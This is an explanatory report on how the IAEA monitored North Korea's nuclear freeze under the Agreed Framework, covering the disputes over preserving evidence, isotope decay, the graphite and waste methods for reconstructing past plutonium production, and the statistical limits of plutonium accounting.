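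North Korea's refusal to let inspectors measure the fuel mattered little for the freeze as long as the seals held, because inspectors only needed to know that the fuel had not been moved. But seals and cameras preserve only what inspectors knew when they installed them. If monitoring is interrupted, inspectors must measure the material again and compare the results with earlier ones. Wolfsthal pointed out in January 2003, a month after North Korea cut the seals, that nobody had a detailed radiation profile of each rod to compare with. Returning inspectors could have checked the serial numbers, the lid bolts, the silt on top of the canisters and the recorded weights of a quarter to a third of them, but they could not have proved rod by rod that the fuel was the same. The refusal therefore weakened the monitoring of the freeze as well as the accounting of past plutonium.

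The canisters also slowed any return to reprocessing. Wolfsthal estimated that North Korea could safely empty at most 8 to 10 canisters a day using all four canning stations, or the whole stock in 40 to 50 days. Two of the stations were in poor condition and North Korean technicians had never used a third efficiently, so emptying them all might take four times as long. But he warned that the technicians had cut corners before when they were in a hurry.

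### The mixer-settlers

Operators separate plutonium from dissolved fuel in mixer-settlers, a series of tanks where motors stir the solution with an oily solvent and the two liquids then settle apart. The solvent takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves most of the waste behind.

North Korea told the IAEA that it had to run the mixers often to keep them in working order, in case the Agreed Framework collapsed and it decided to resume its programme. The agency accepted this, left the area unsealed and let operators run the mixers briefly each month while inspectors watched. Inspectors could visit at short notice between those sessions, but they could not be sure that the operators kept to the limit, because the operators had time to switch the motors off before anyone arrived.

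To monitor the mixers, the IAEA planned to use sensors that detect the vibration and magnetic signals of a running motor. The sensors would record little more than when the mixers ran and for how long, but the agency could compare the total running time with what maintenance required. North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996 and to the installation in 1998. The IAEA had installed the first part of the system by August 1999, more than three and a half years after the first agreement.

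The sensors could not identify the liquid in the tanks. In June 1998 North Korea asked to run a hydraulic test on the mixer-settlers, and the IAEA withheld approval until it could be sure the test would not wash away or alter traces of past reprocessing. North Korea also refused to let the agency seal parts of the process or take samples anywhere in the plant.

This gap in the monitoring was serious only in combination with the unresolved accounting. Running the mixers produces plutonium only if the operators have dissolved fuel to put through them, and all the spent fuel the IAEA knew about was in the monitored pond. A secret campaign would have needed fuel that North Korea had taken out of the reactor earlier and hidden. Nobody had evidence of such a stock, but the IAEA could not rule one out because it had never established what North Korea removed from the core in 1989.

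### Access to technical buildings

Each frozen site also had support buildings, which the IAEA called technical buildings. North Korea said in November 1994 that some of these had changed their function, so the two sides left them out of the freeze. The IAEA understood the agreed procedures to include occasional visits to these buildings to confirm their new use. In 1996 and 1997, however, North Korea said it had agreed to freeze buildings directly related to its nuclear programme but not those related indirectly. It would consider requests to visit case by case, but did not accept that inspectors had a right to visit.

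American officials told GAO they had no evidence that these buildings were misused. They thought the agency was worried about the precedent, since North Korea might later use the same argument to keep inspectors out of more important places. The inspectors also had a practical reason for concern, because people could move equipment from a monitored building to a nearby one that inspectors couldn't enter. Monitoring one building therefore gave weaker evidence than monitoring the whole site.

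The IAEA gained some leverage in 1998, when North Korea asked to build an oil-fired boiler at the 5 MW(e) reactor site to make electricity and heat, using turbines and generators already in buildings there. The agency did not object, provided its inspectors could visit the boiler house and related support buildings to confirm that the new work was unrelated to the frozen programme. North Korea confirmed this understanding on 22 May 1998, but in June it was still denying access to technical buildings at three of the sites. It opened some of them between mid-2000 and mid-2001, after a dispute of about four years. By then the two sides had held sixteen rounds of technical talks, and the IAEA listed the access among the "day-to-day problems" they had resolved.

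### Missing graphite and reactor parts

To monitor the parts that North Korea had already made for its two unfinished reactors, the IAEA needed a full list of the parts and their locations, which North Korea did not provide. The most important parts were the graphite blocks for the reactor cores.

North Korea said that it had made about half of the blocks for the 50 MW(e) reactor and none for the 200 MW(e) reactor, because it had stopped making parts in July 1993, when it began discussing light-water reactors with the United States. GAO reasoned that all the blocks for the smaller reactor should have been ready, since the former defense secretary's testimony gave a completion date of 1995. That date may have been too early, however. Wolfsthal thought that both reactors had been several years from completion in 1994, and if he was right, a half-finished set of blocks is less suspicious.

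In January 1997 North Korea accepted that the graphite blocks for the 50 MW(e) reactor fell under IAEA monitoring and presented about half of the required number. A year later it presented some more. The IAEA asked to take samples to check that the blocks were nuclear-grade, because ordinary graphite contains impurities that absorb too many neutrons for a reactor to work. North Korea refused, and was still refusing in 2000. Without samples, inspectors could not rule out that they were monitoring ordinary graphite while the nuclear-grade blocks were somewhere else.

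Seals could not solve this problem. Inspectors could confirm that blocks they had seen stayed in place, but they had no independent record of how many North Korea had made. The dispute over the 1992 declaration had raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hidden blocks would not have produced plutonium during the freeze, but they could have shortened the time needed to finish a reactor afterwards. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Moon, 2003), a study for the US Sandia National Laboratories, still listed the location of key reactor components among the open questions.

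### The finding and its limits

Despite these disputes, the IAEA was confident that operation and construction had stopped at all five sites. American officials shared this view. A senior State Department official told GAO in 1997 that there was "no real problem" in monitoring the freeze in the short term.

The confidence was well founded. To make more plutonium from scratch, North Korea would have had to fuel and run a reactor, unload it and reprocess the fuel, and inspectors were watching the plants for each step. US intelligence also expected to be able to see a reactor restart from outside. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) states that North Korea never resumed construction of either of the two large reactors, even after the inspectors had gone. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes the dismantlement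 of the 50 MW(e) reactor.

In its annual safeguards reviews for 1996, 1997 and 1998, the agency also declared that it could not rule out that North Korea had diverted nuclear material. This finding and the one on the freeze were both true, because the freeze finding covered only activity at five known sites since November 1994, while the diversion finding covered all the nuclear material in the country. That included whatever North Korea had separated before inspections began, which the inspectors' seals could not help them find. The agency had also learned of a pilot plant where North Korea had made the reactor's first load of fuel. North Korea said that it had dismantled this plant and would discuss such places only "when the time comes".

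The seals at Yongbyon could not have revealed uranium enrichment, which the freeze did not cover and which needs no reactor, graphite or spent fuel. Alvarez dated North Korea's enrichment efforts to 1998 or perhaps a little earlier, in the middle of the freeze. In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that the agency wrote to Pyongyang on 17 and 18 October to ask whether this was accurate, and still had no direct answer by the end of the year. The safeguards agreement would have required North Korea to declare any such programme, but inspectors had no routine way to look for one at undeclared sites. Moon wrote in December 2003 that even the programme's location was largely a matter of conjecture.

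## Keeping evidence of past production intact

Monitoring the idle plants could not show inspectors what North Korea had done there before 1994. When the accounting began, they would have to rely on traces left by the earlier activity. Postponing the accounting therefore meant that someone had to keep those traces available and be able to show later that nobody had tampered with them. This work was urgent because some of the traces were already fading.

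The IAEA called keeping this evidence intact preservation of information. Three weeks after the Agreed Framework was signed, Blix told the IAEA Board that full compliance included taking every step the agency considered necessary to "preserve, intact, all information" relevant to the 1992 declaration. According to the IAEA, he also thought it would be better for everyone if North Korea cooperated promptly. In September 1995 the IAEA General Conference, the yearly meeting of member states, urged North Korea to preserve the information, and it repeated the appeal in each of the next six years. The Framework itself did not expressly require North Korea to do so.

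### What had to survive

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could be lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating records | When the reactor and the reprocessing plant ran, and with which fuel | Someone could hide, rewrite or discard them |
| About 8,000 spent rods from the 1994 discharge | How much plutonium the core had made, and over how many years | Decay and corrosion |
| Rods removed before 1994 | How the reactor had run in its early years | Decay, corrosion, reprocessing |
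| Liquid waste at the reprocessing plant | Which fuel the plant had processed, and roughly how much | Operators could drain, dilute or mix it |
| The reactor's graphite | How many neutrons the core had absorbed in its whole life | Dismantling the reactor, or restarting it |
| Two suspected waste sites | Whether North Korea had hidden waste from other campaigns | North Korea could empty them |

Records tie the physical traces to dates. May and colleagues thought the reactor operator's log books would help a good deal, because measurements on the fuel would not be enough to reconstruct the reactor's history accurately. But records are easy to falsify, and an inspector who first sees a log book in 2001 may not be able to tell whether someone wrote it in 1988 or in 2000.

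Corrosion had moved some of the plutonium out of the spent rods and into the sludge at the bottom of the pond, perhaps as much as a kilogram by May and colleagues' estimate. Measuring only the rods would therefore underestimate the total plutonium. In some canisters, uranium had reacted with leftover water, raising the pressure inside.

Rods removed before 1994 stopped absorbing neutrons when they left the core, so they contained a record of the reactor's early years that later operation had not altered. According to GAO, the IAEA believed that these rods might hold critical evidence about the reactor's history. North Korea said there were few of them. By its account, about 100 rods had failed in the reactor, 86 had gone to the reprocessing plant, and the rest were too badly damaged to lift out of the sludge.

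The two suspected waste sites lay outside the freeze, so inspectors had no seals or cameras there. The buried site, near the unfinished 50 MW(e) reactor, had two cylindrical tanks, each nearly six metres across. Some of the trees on top died within months, and North Korea planted more. The other site, the basement of Building 500, had four large pits for tanks of liquid waste and six smaller compartments for solid waste, all under concrete slabs. If North Korea had secretly reprocessed a whole core, May and colleagues expected about 50 tonnes of uranium there and 30,000 curies of caesium-137, a long-lived fission product.

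North Korea had instead declared another waste site nearby, which it said had been in use since 1977. May and colleagues found that this site did not exist until mid-1992, so inspectors needed evidence of a site's age as well as its contents.

### What eight years of decay removes

The fraction of a radioactive isotope left after a time *t* is 2 to the power of −*t*/*T*, where *T* is its half-life. The fuel left the reactor in the spring of 1994, and the inspectors left North Korea in December 2002, slightly more than eight years later. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so after eight years, or just over ten half-lives, about one atom in 1,200 remains.

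| Isotope | Half-life | Left after eight years | What it tells an analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | Under 0.1% | How hard the reactor ran in the last year or two before the rod came out |
| Ruthenium-106 | 372 days | About 0.4% | The same, over a slightly longer period, and how much of the fission came from plutonium |
| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | About 7% | How intensely the reactor irradiated the rod and, compared with caesium-137, how long ago the rod came out |
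| Plutonium-241 | 14.3 years | About 68% | When someone last separated the plutonium |
| Caesium-137 | 30.1 years | About 83% | How much fission took place in the rod altogether |

The short-lived isotopes mattered because they could help show whether the fuel discharged in 1994 dated from 1986 or 1989. Caesium-137 decays so slowly that it keeps accumulating while a rod is in the core, and a rod holds about 1.5 times as much after eight years of steady running as after five. But after two or three years, cerium-144 decays as fast as fission produces it, so its amount depends only on recent power.

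Comparing a rod's caesium-137 with its cerium-144 helps an analyst tell how long the rod was in the reactor. At the same recent power, a rod loaded in 1986 would have about 1.5 times as much caesium-137 per unit of cerium-144 as one loaded in 1989. Caesium-137 alone is less useful because a rod that spent eight years at moderate power looks much like one that spent five years at higher power.

The ratio of the two isotopes also does not depend, in principle, on where a rod sat in the core, because both form in proportion to the power at that spot. This made the comparison especially valuable after the hurried discharge of May 1994 had jumbled the rods. A real calculation would be harder, because the reactor had not run steadily and caesium leaks out of corroded fuel. It would also need an independent record of when the reactor ran, but US satellite observations of steam above the cooling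 tower had provided a rough one.

About 17 per cent of the cerium-144 remained when canning began, two years after the discharge, and about 3 per cent remained by April 1998, when the work was nearly complete. Canning was the best remaining opportunity to take the measurements, but North Korea refused to allow them. In 1998 GAO wrote that the isotopes needed to work out a rod's history without cutting it up were "dying out". The alternative was to ship rods abroad and take them apart in a laboratory, at much greater cost.

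The early rods had begun losing evidence to radioactive decay long before the freeze. A rod removed in 1989 would have lost almost 99 per cent of its cerium-144 and 97 per cent of its ruthenium-106 by 1994. The agency warned in September 1995 that delay would bring "limitations in accuracy", and three years later GAO judged the situation "far worse".

Dating by americium also becomes less precise, though much more slowly. In July 1992, when inspectors wiped the glove boxes, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 differed by at least 50 per cent from one campaign to the next, so even a rough measurement could tell the campaigns apart. Ten years later the three ratios would be about 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88, and the gaps would have shrunk to 11 or 12 per cent. A careful laboratory could probably still distinguish three campaigns a year apart, but with less room for error.

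### Evidence that lasts

Some of the evidence would have survived almost any delay. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 have half-lives of thousands of years, so their proportions in fuel or waste hardly change in a decade. Energy Department officials told GAO that inspectors could measure the total plutonium in the spent fuel whenever North Korea allowed it. Delaying that measurement added cost but made little difference to the result. Caesium-137 decays faster, but the 30,000 curies that May and colleagues expected in Building 500 would still be about 25,000 after eight years, and analysts can correct for that loss using the half-life.

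The graphite in the reactor core may have been the most valuable of these lasting records. Neutrons irreversibly change the isotopic make-up of trace impurities in the graphite, such as boron. The graphite blocks stay in place when the fuel is replaced, so they hold a cumulative record of neutron exposure from every core the reactor has burned. If North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, the graphite would show more exposure than the fuel in the pond could explain.

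The freeze protected the graphite without any special provision. The reactor stayed shut down, so no new neutron exposure obscured the graphite's record of past operation, and the Framework scheduled dismantlement after the accounting. A restart would have made that record harder to read, but analysts could still have subtracted the new exposure if they knew how the reactor had run since.

### The waste tanks

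The liquid waste at the reprocessing plant would also have kept its isotopic record for decades if nobody interfered with it. One side of the mismatch found in 1992 came from the plutonium left in this waste. May and colleagues describe vaults of low-level and intermediate-level waste along the eastern side of the building, and two tanks of highly radioactive waste at its south-eastern end. Most of the declared high-level waste, by volume, was in four tanks in an underground vault about 120 metres away.

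Seals and cameras work well for solid objects such as fuel canisters, because a camera can record anyone lifting a canister out of its rack. Liquid waste is harder to monitor this way because it can leave a tank through a pipe. An IAEA official told GAO that the waste tanks were part of a complex piping system that inspectors could not reach. If the system was working, operators could remove or alter the waste without breaking a seal. North Korea said the valves were closed, but the IAEA could not check this and worried that operators might use these or other valves and pumps.

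It therefore asked to fit the tanks with electromanometers, which measure the pressure of a liquid at fixed depths. Pressure at any depth equals the density of the liquid times gravity times the height of liquid above. The difference in pressure between two points a known distance apart gives the density, which together with the pressure near the bottom gives the level.

Suppose a tank holds two metres of waste with a density of 1.20 tonnes per cubic metre. Adding 20 centimetres of water raises the level to 2.20 metres and lowers the density to about 1.18. Draining half a metre of waste and replacing it with water returns the level to two metres but lowers the density to 1.15. Because the instruments run continuously, they would also record the level falling and recovering.

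The instruments could not identify isotopes, so inspectors would still have needed samples to learn what the waste contained. They also could not reveal what operators had done before installation, including during the gaps in surveillance in 1993 and early 1994. But they could have established that the contents had stayed the same from a known date onwards.

North Korea attributed that mismatch to solution left over from a 1975 experiment. In *Letter Dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, the country's UN ambassador, Pak (1995), sent the NPT review conference a statement in which North Korea's atomic energy department repeated this explanation and called the "inconsistencies" a "deliberate fabrication". If this explanation was true, one old batch of liquid had been enough to cause an international crisis, which shows why small disturbances mattered.

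If the waste originally matched the metal, at 2.44 per cent plutonium-240, adding one gram of plutonium containing no plutonium-240 to every 12 grams in the waste would lower the average to the observed 2.25 per cent. If the tanks held most of the 40 grams that Albright's breakdown assigns to waste and equipment, North Korea's explanation would require the old solution to have contained roughly three grams. According to May and colleagues, North Korea admitted to making less than one gram in its early work with the research reactor, so the explanation works only if the tanks held far less plutonium. By the same arithmetic, an operator with a few grams of suitable plutonium could have shifted the average in either direction.

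North Korea refused the instruments from January 1995 onwards, arguing that the waste belonged to the later accounting. This argument had some logic, because readings that showed the waste had not moved would also show how much there was, a clue to how much fuel the plant had processed. But the IAEA had a good reason to treat the instruments as freeze monitoring as well, since moving solutions through a frozen reprocessing plant would break the freeze. The IAEA was still reporting North Korea's refusal in August 1999.

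Nobody has produced evidence that North Korea altered the waste. The refusal still made the waste less valuable as evidence, because critics of any later analysis could object that operators had interfered with the tanks during the freeze. That would have hurt North Korea too if its declaration had been honest, since the waste might have been its best defence.

### Seventeen rounds of talks

The IAEA and North Korea discussed these matters in technical meetings, held roughly twice a year. The first two rounds, in November 1994 and January 1995, concentrated on monitoring the freeze and did not get to preserving evidence. North Korea called off the round planned for spring 1995 because its negotiations with the United States over the light-water reactors had stalled and it saw little point in meeting the agency. From then on, North Korea repeatedly tied progress with the IAEA to progress on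 the reactors.

At the third round, in September 1995, the IAEA handed over a detailed paper listing the information that North Korea had to preserve. North Korean officials said they would study it. The two sides discussed it in January 1996 but did not reach agreement. Blix told the UN Security Council that autumn that the IAEA team had warned that any possibility of verifying the declaration "might be lost" without an early agreement.

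North Korea presented a paper of its own at the fifth round, on 27 June 1996. It adopted a few of the IAEA's measures, and Blix called it a step in the right direction. But it didn't propose how to carry them out, gave only limited information about the plants that inspectors already visited, and left out the "other" facilities, which included the waste sites and the pilot plant that had made the reactor's first fuel. The IAEA refused to split the information into one part for now and another for later.

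The next five rounds, from September 1996 to June 1998, produced nothing on preservation. In November 1996 Blix told the Security Council that he could give no assurance that North Korea was keeping the information. By August 1997 the IAEA thought another meeting would be pointless until KEDO broke ground for the reactors. KEDO did so on 19 August, but the IAEA reported no progress in the October round either.

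North Korea finally moved on one item, its documents, in October 1998, when it tabled a revised list giving their titles, the periods they covered and a short description of each. In March 1999 the IAEA told North Korea that documents were missing from the list. The list also gave no method of preservation and covered only records. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, had already told the Board in November 1998 that, unless North Korea preserved the information in a verifiable way, checking its compliance would be "difficult, if not impossible". He repeated this in a December 1999 letter, which *Letter Dated 20 December 1999 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1999) passed to the Security Council. The thirteenth round had just ended with little tangible progress.

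The IAEA reported that, from February 2000, inspectors could look at records to identify, list and describe them. Construction of the light-water reactors began that month, after years of site preparation. The timing fits North Korea's claim that it would reciprocate as the project advanced, though it had not done so after the earlier groundbreaking.

Listing records lets inspectors notice later if a document has disappeared, but it does not stop anyone from changing the contents. The IAEA therefore asked to seal the records, and by its account North Korea refused. More than five years after delivering its requirements, the agency had seen some of the papers but had not secured any.

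In September 2000 the IAEA calculated that the whole verification would take three to four years, and it shifted its emphasis to pressing North Korea to begin that work. The agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea refused to discuss such a programme and that 17 rounds of talks brought no progress on the key issues. The last round was in Vienna in November 2001. North Korea still opposed an immediate start, citing delays in carrying out the Agreed Framework, according to *Aplicación del Acuerdo de salvaguardias entre el Organismo y la República Popular*, the Spanish text of the IAEA's 2002 report. The agency tried several times in 2002 to arrange another meeting and failed.

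### Whether the demands were premature

North Korea had a serious argument against measuring the plutonium in the fuel or sampling the waste in 1996. The agreed trigger for verification was still years away, and the country had already shut its plants in return for reactors that were behind schedule. Either step would have revealed much of what North Korea had bargained to withhold, and it would have lost the leverage that made the United States keep building the reactors.

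North Korean officials also denied that they were neglecting the evidence. At the fifth round they argued that the existing monitoring was preserving information and that they had already provided a lot of it. Their 1995 statement said they had unloaded the reactor in a way that allowed later measurement, with cameras and a rod counter running and two IAEA inspectors on site. Their claim about the monitoring was partly true. IAEA seals kept the known fuel in place, and the shutdown kept the graphite undisturbed.

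The IAEA distinguished between preserving evidence and examining it. The parties could always postpone the accounting further, but it would be useful only if the evidence survived, because lost information could not be recovered. The agency also denied that it was asking for anything special, since the requirements in its 1995 paper applied to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its officials told GAO that North Korea's promise to provide the information eventually was not a sufficient or acceptable guarantee.

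The IAEA had a much stronger case than North Korea on the measures that preserved evidence. Sealing a cabinet of log books reveals nothing about their contents, so North Korea could have accepted it without starting the accounting. The tank instruments would have revealed a little more. North Korea had a stronger objection to the plutonium measurements, because they were part of the accounting itself and the information would still have been there in 2002.

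Fission products were the hardest evidence to preserve because they decay, so only measurements could keep a record of them. One solution would have been to record the gamma spectra during canning and seal the data, unread, until the trigger. North Korea would have kept its bargaining position, and analysts would later have had readings from 1996.

Washington relied mostly on the reactors as an incentive for North Korea to preserve the evidence. State Department officials told GAO that preservation was the main problem with the agreement, and they warned North Korea that failing to keep the information could later stop work on the reactors. That threat was persuasive only if North Korea expected the evidence to support its declaration, or was ready to correct the declaration. If the evidence would have exposed a diversion, North Korea had a reason to let it deteriorate. By the time anyone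 asked for the evidence, KEDO would have spent a great deal of money on the reactors, and its members might have settled for a less certain answer.

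## How past production would have been accounted for

Even if North Korea had preserved all the evidence, the IAEA would still have had to use it to estimate how many kilograms of plutonium the country had produced, and compare that with the roughly 90 grams it had declared. As Wolfsthal pointed out, this would require much wider access to the plutonium plants than verifying a freeze.

Inspectors could use two methods to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated. At the reactor, they could estimate all the plutonium it had ever made and subtract what was in the rods still in the pond, leaving the amount removed in earlier fuel. At the reprocessing plant, they could estimate from the waste how much fuel the operators had dissolved, and so how much plutonium they had separated. Both calculations would give a figure too small to distinguish from zero if North Korea's declaration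 was true, but several kilograms if it had secretly reprocessed a whole core. In the second case, inspectors would expect to see the metal.

By 2001 the IAEA had an unpublished plan for this work, which included what to do if inspectors found large amounts of hidden waste. May and colleagues understood that, if the agency kept to Blix's recommendations, it would not begin without access to the two suspected waste sites. Moon's list of outstanding tasks included more surface swipes at the reprocessing plant and work on the rods, the liquid waste, the operating records and the two sites.

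### What the reactor had made

Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons, so a neutron counter beside a rod gives an estimate of its plutonium-240 content. Because plutonium-240 builds up with irradiation, analysts can then work out the total plutonium. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) uses a computer model to estimate that the fuel discharged in 1994 held about 27.6 kilograms of plutonium. That is about 3.4 grams a rod, at most 0.2 grams of it plutonium-240, an amount that emits roughly 200 neutrons a second. Analysts would have to subtract the neutrons emitted by the rod's uranium.

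May and colleagues thought that gamma readings from structural materials inside the empty reactor, together with the log books, might help reconstruct its operating history.

Inspectors could have determined the reactor's total output from its graphite, without any operating history. The physicist Steve Fetter proposed the graphite isotope ratio method in 1993, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed it and tried it on old American plutonium reactors. PNNL's *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report*, published in 1999, called it a "demonstrated concept", so the technique was available during the freeze.

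The method relies on impurities such as boron. Natural boron is 19.9 per cent boron-10 and 80.1 per cent boron-11, a ratio of about 0.25. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs. Technicians drill plugs about one centimetre wide and two centimetres long from many points in the core and measure the ratio in each. Analysts use a reactor model to convert each ratio into the amount of plutonium made in the neighbouring fuel, then fit a smooth function to the results and add up the plutonium across the core.

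Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, tested the method on a simulated Yongbyon core with 200 sampling points in one quarter of it. The method gave an estimate of 42.84 kilograms of plutonium, 1.1 per cent more than the 42.39 kilograms in the full simulation. The test compared one model with another, so it left out the errors that real graphite and imperfect knowledge of the reactor would introduce.

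A hidden core should have been easy to detect. In Kang's simulation, the boron ratio at the reactor's centre had fallen to 0.0033 by the time the fuel had produced 1,100 megawatt-days of heat per tonne. The ratio falls roughly exponentially with exposure, so it would have been about 0.023 after 600 megawatt-days per tonne, a typical estimate for the fuel in the pond. An earlier core would have added about 185 megawatt-days per tonne, the figure that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume for a 1989 discharge, and lowered the ratio to about 0.011. A laboratory could hardly miss a twofold difference. By the two researchers' formula, a 6 per cent error in measuring a ratio this low causes only about a 2 per cent error in the exposure.

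The graphite would show how much plutonium the reactor had made, but not when operators removed fuel, whether they reprocessed it or where the plutonium went. It also could not show anything about the small research reactor, which uses water instead of graphite as its moderator. May and colleagues thought operators could have irradiated uranium targets there and made perhaps as much as four kilograms of plutonium. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005*, some US intelligence agencies believed North Korea had separated one or two kilograms of undeclared plutonium from this source.

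### What the waste contained

The two suspected sites would have provided a separate estimate of past plutonium production. Each megawatt-day of heat leaves about 3.3 curies of caesium-137 in the fuel, and nearly all of it goes into the waste when operators dissolve the rods. The 30,000 curies that May and colleagues expected under Building 500 would correspond to about 9,000 megawatt-days, or roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium at Albright's 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. The weight of uranium in the sludge would provide a check. Spread over 50 tonnes, 9,000 megawatt-days is 180 per tonne, which is about what a core removed in 1989 should have.

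These calculations work only if inspectors find all the waste and can sample it properly. Sludge settles unevenly, and one tank may hold liquid from several campaigns. Analysts would also have to subtract the plutonium the operators had failed to recover, an amount they could learn only from the same samples. The other suspected site, buried near the research reactor, mattered mainly because it might hold waste from irradiated targets, which the graphite could not provide evidence about.

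### Records and people

The IAEA claimed a right to see old operating records. But according to May and colleagues, a state is not legally required to let inspectors interview its staff or visit places beyond its declared nuclear sites unless the IAEA asks for a special inspection. The Framework's promise of "all steps" the agency considered necessary was broader and might have covered interviews, though North Korea could have disputed this.

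An operator can easily falsify one log book, but a false reactor log is much harder to make consistent with the fuel rods, the graphite, the fuel plant's output and the American satellite record of steam from the cooling tower. The records would have been most useful as an account for inspectors to check against the measurements, and staff who had worked at the plants could have explained innocent discrepancies.

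### Why the work would take years

The IAEA's Director General told the IAEA General Conference and the UN General Assembly that verification would take three to four years. May and colleagues presumed that the Director General was assuming North Korean cooperation. Their own summary gives two to four years, also with cooperation, though they cautioned that the time was hard to estimate. The ranges overlap, and the difference may only reflect different assumptions about how smoothly the work would go.

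The IAEA's plan was secret, so there is no public breakdown of the three to four years, but GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998) lists the time-consuming tasks. Someone would have to dig up the buried waste site. The agency would have to translate, analyse and authenticate documents on the whole nuclear programme, then follow up any leads. If the short-lived isotopes had decayed too far, a laboratory abroad would also have to cut up some of the rods.

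Much of this work had to be done in sequence. Inspectors needed results from the rods and the waste before they knew which questions to ask about the records, and the answers might send them to a new site where they would need more samples. If North Korea amended its declaration, they would have to check the new one. The agency was also short of staff and money. May and colleagues described it as struggling to keep up its routine inspections elsewhere, and urged it to assemble everything it already knew and develop its measurement methods in advance. American officials told GAO that the accuracy and speed of any method would depend on North Korea's willingness to allow sampling and on how much the United States and others would pay.

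### Eight kilograms or six

May and colleagues expected that the plutonium accounts might not balance even if North Korea were open with inspectors. In their example, inspectors conclude from the waste sites that North Korea separated 8 kilograms of plutonium. North Korea has by then changed its declaration to 6 kilograms and presents that amount to the IAEA. It opens many of its facilities and lets inspectors interview workers, but the 2-kilogram difference "may never be fully resolved".

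Inspectors can weigh the 6 kilograms of metal to within a few grams, so all the uncertainty is in the 8 kilograms, which they have inferred from sludge and reactor physics. The missing 2 kilograms might be an error in that inference, plutonium lost in pipes and scrap, or metal hidden in a tunnel. More samples would reduce the error but take more time, and no sample could replace a lost operating record. The waste shows only that someone separated the plutonium, so it would hold no further trace of hidden metal.

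May and colleagues suggested that a realistic goal might be to allow a gap of about 25 per cent of the plutonium inferred from the waste, or 2 kilograms in this case. The IAEA might then accept the accounting as complete if North Korea had cooperated fully and no further sites needed inspection. If there were signs of concealment, it would be unlikely to accept a gap of more than a few kilograms. They also thought the US Congress would probably not tolerate a gap above about 8 kilograms, however cooperative North Korea seemed.

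If North Korea knew that inspectors would accept a 25 per cent gap, it could declare three-quarters of its plutonium and keep the rest. Two kilograms is less than the 4 kilograms that the US Department of Energy has said can be enough for a bomb, but North Korea reportedly said later that its first nuclear test, in October 2006, used only 2 kilograms.

### How accurate the balance had to be

"Material unaccounted for" is inspectors' term for the difference between the plutonium that should exist and the plutonium they can find. The size of the error in this difference determines what inspectors can conclude, as Acton explains in *Verifying North Korea's Nuclear Programme* (2009) and in his lecture slides from the same year. Every nuclear plant has some material unaccounted for, and Acton notes that it is indistinguishable from diversion.

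Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If nothing is missing, the measured gap will exceed 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time, so inspectors who raise the alarm above that level will wrongly accuse an honest state one time in twenty. To catch a cheat 95 per cent of the time, the missing amount must lie another 1.645σ above the alarm level. The smallest amount they can reliably detect is therefore

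1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For 3.3σ to equal one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, σ must be about 2.4 kilograms. The alarm level is then 4 kilograms.

At that accuracy, the 2-kilogram gap in May and colleagues' example would not raise an alarm, because measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. But a state that had hidden 4 kilograms would go undetected half the time.

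Acton estimated σ at 5 to 10 kilograms for North Korea, depending on how far it cooperated.

| Standard deviation (σ) | Gap that raises the alarm | Chance of detecting a missing 8 kg | Missing amount detected 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 kg | 4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |
| 5 kg | 8 kg | 48% | 16 kg |
| 10 kg | 16 kg | 20% | 33 kg |

With a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, inspectors could detect a missing 8 kilograms 95 per cent of the time if they lowered the alarm level to about zero, but they would then accuse an honest state about half the time. Acton concluded that governments would have to accept more missed diversions, more false alarms or both, or judge compliance by entirely different criteria.

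Acton's figure covers North Korea's whole plutonium programme as of 2009, not the past production whose accounting the Agreed Framework postponed. By 2009 the country had reprocessed the fuel from the pond, run the reactor for two more campaigns and used some plutonium in a test. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt put the reactor's production up to 2007 at about 52 kilograms, nearly twice what the fuel discharged in 1994 held. During the freeze, that fuel was still in sealed canisters, and the dispute concerned a much smaller amount of plutonium.

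The accounting could probably have been more accurate in 2001 than in 2009, but perhaps not by much. The best guide is a test of the graphite method in the 1990s at Trawsfynydd, a British power station. According to Acton's slides, the method gave 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, plus or minus 0.19 (about 5 per cent), and came within 0.1 tonnes of the correct answer. If Yongbyon had made 36 kilograms, including 8 in a hidden core, the same percentage error would be 1.9 kilograms. Assuming a 5 per cent error for the plutonium in the pond as well, that error would be 1.4 kilograms. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.3 kilograms.

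On these assumptions, estimates from the graphite and the rods together would have just met the 2.4-kilogram requirement. An independent estimate from the waste, also accurate to about 2 kilograms, would have reduced the combined error to about 1.5 kilograms, small enough to detect 5 missing kilograms reliably. With North Korea's full cooperation, inspectors could probably have told whether it had hidden a whole core's plutonium, but they could not have ruled out a hidden kilogram or two.

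### How much certainty is enough

Governments can use statistics to work out what they could detect with a given error, but not to decide whether a false alarm or a missed diversion is worse. A false alarm could have ended a deal that was keeping the plants shut, while a missed diversion could have left North Korea with a bomb and two new reactors. American, South Korean and Japanese officials could reasonably have weighed those risks differently. May and colleagues found no preset standard for acceptable uncertainty, described the acceptable level as a subject of negotiation, and expected the final judgement to be "political in nature".

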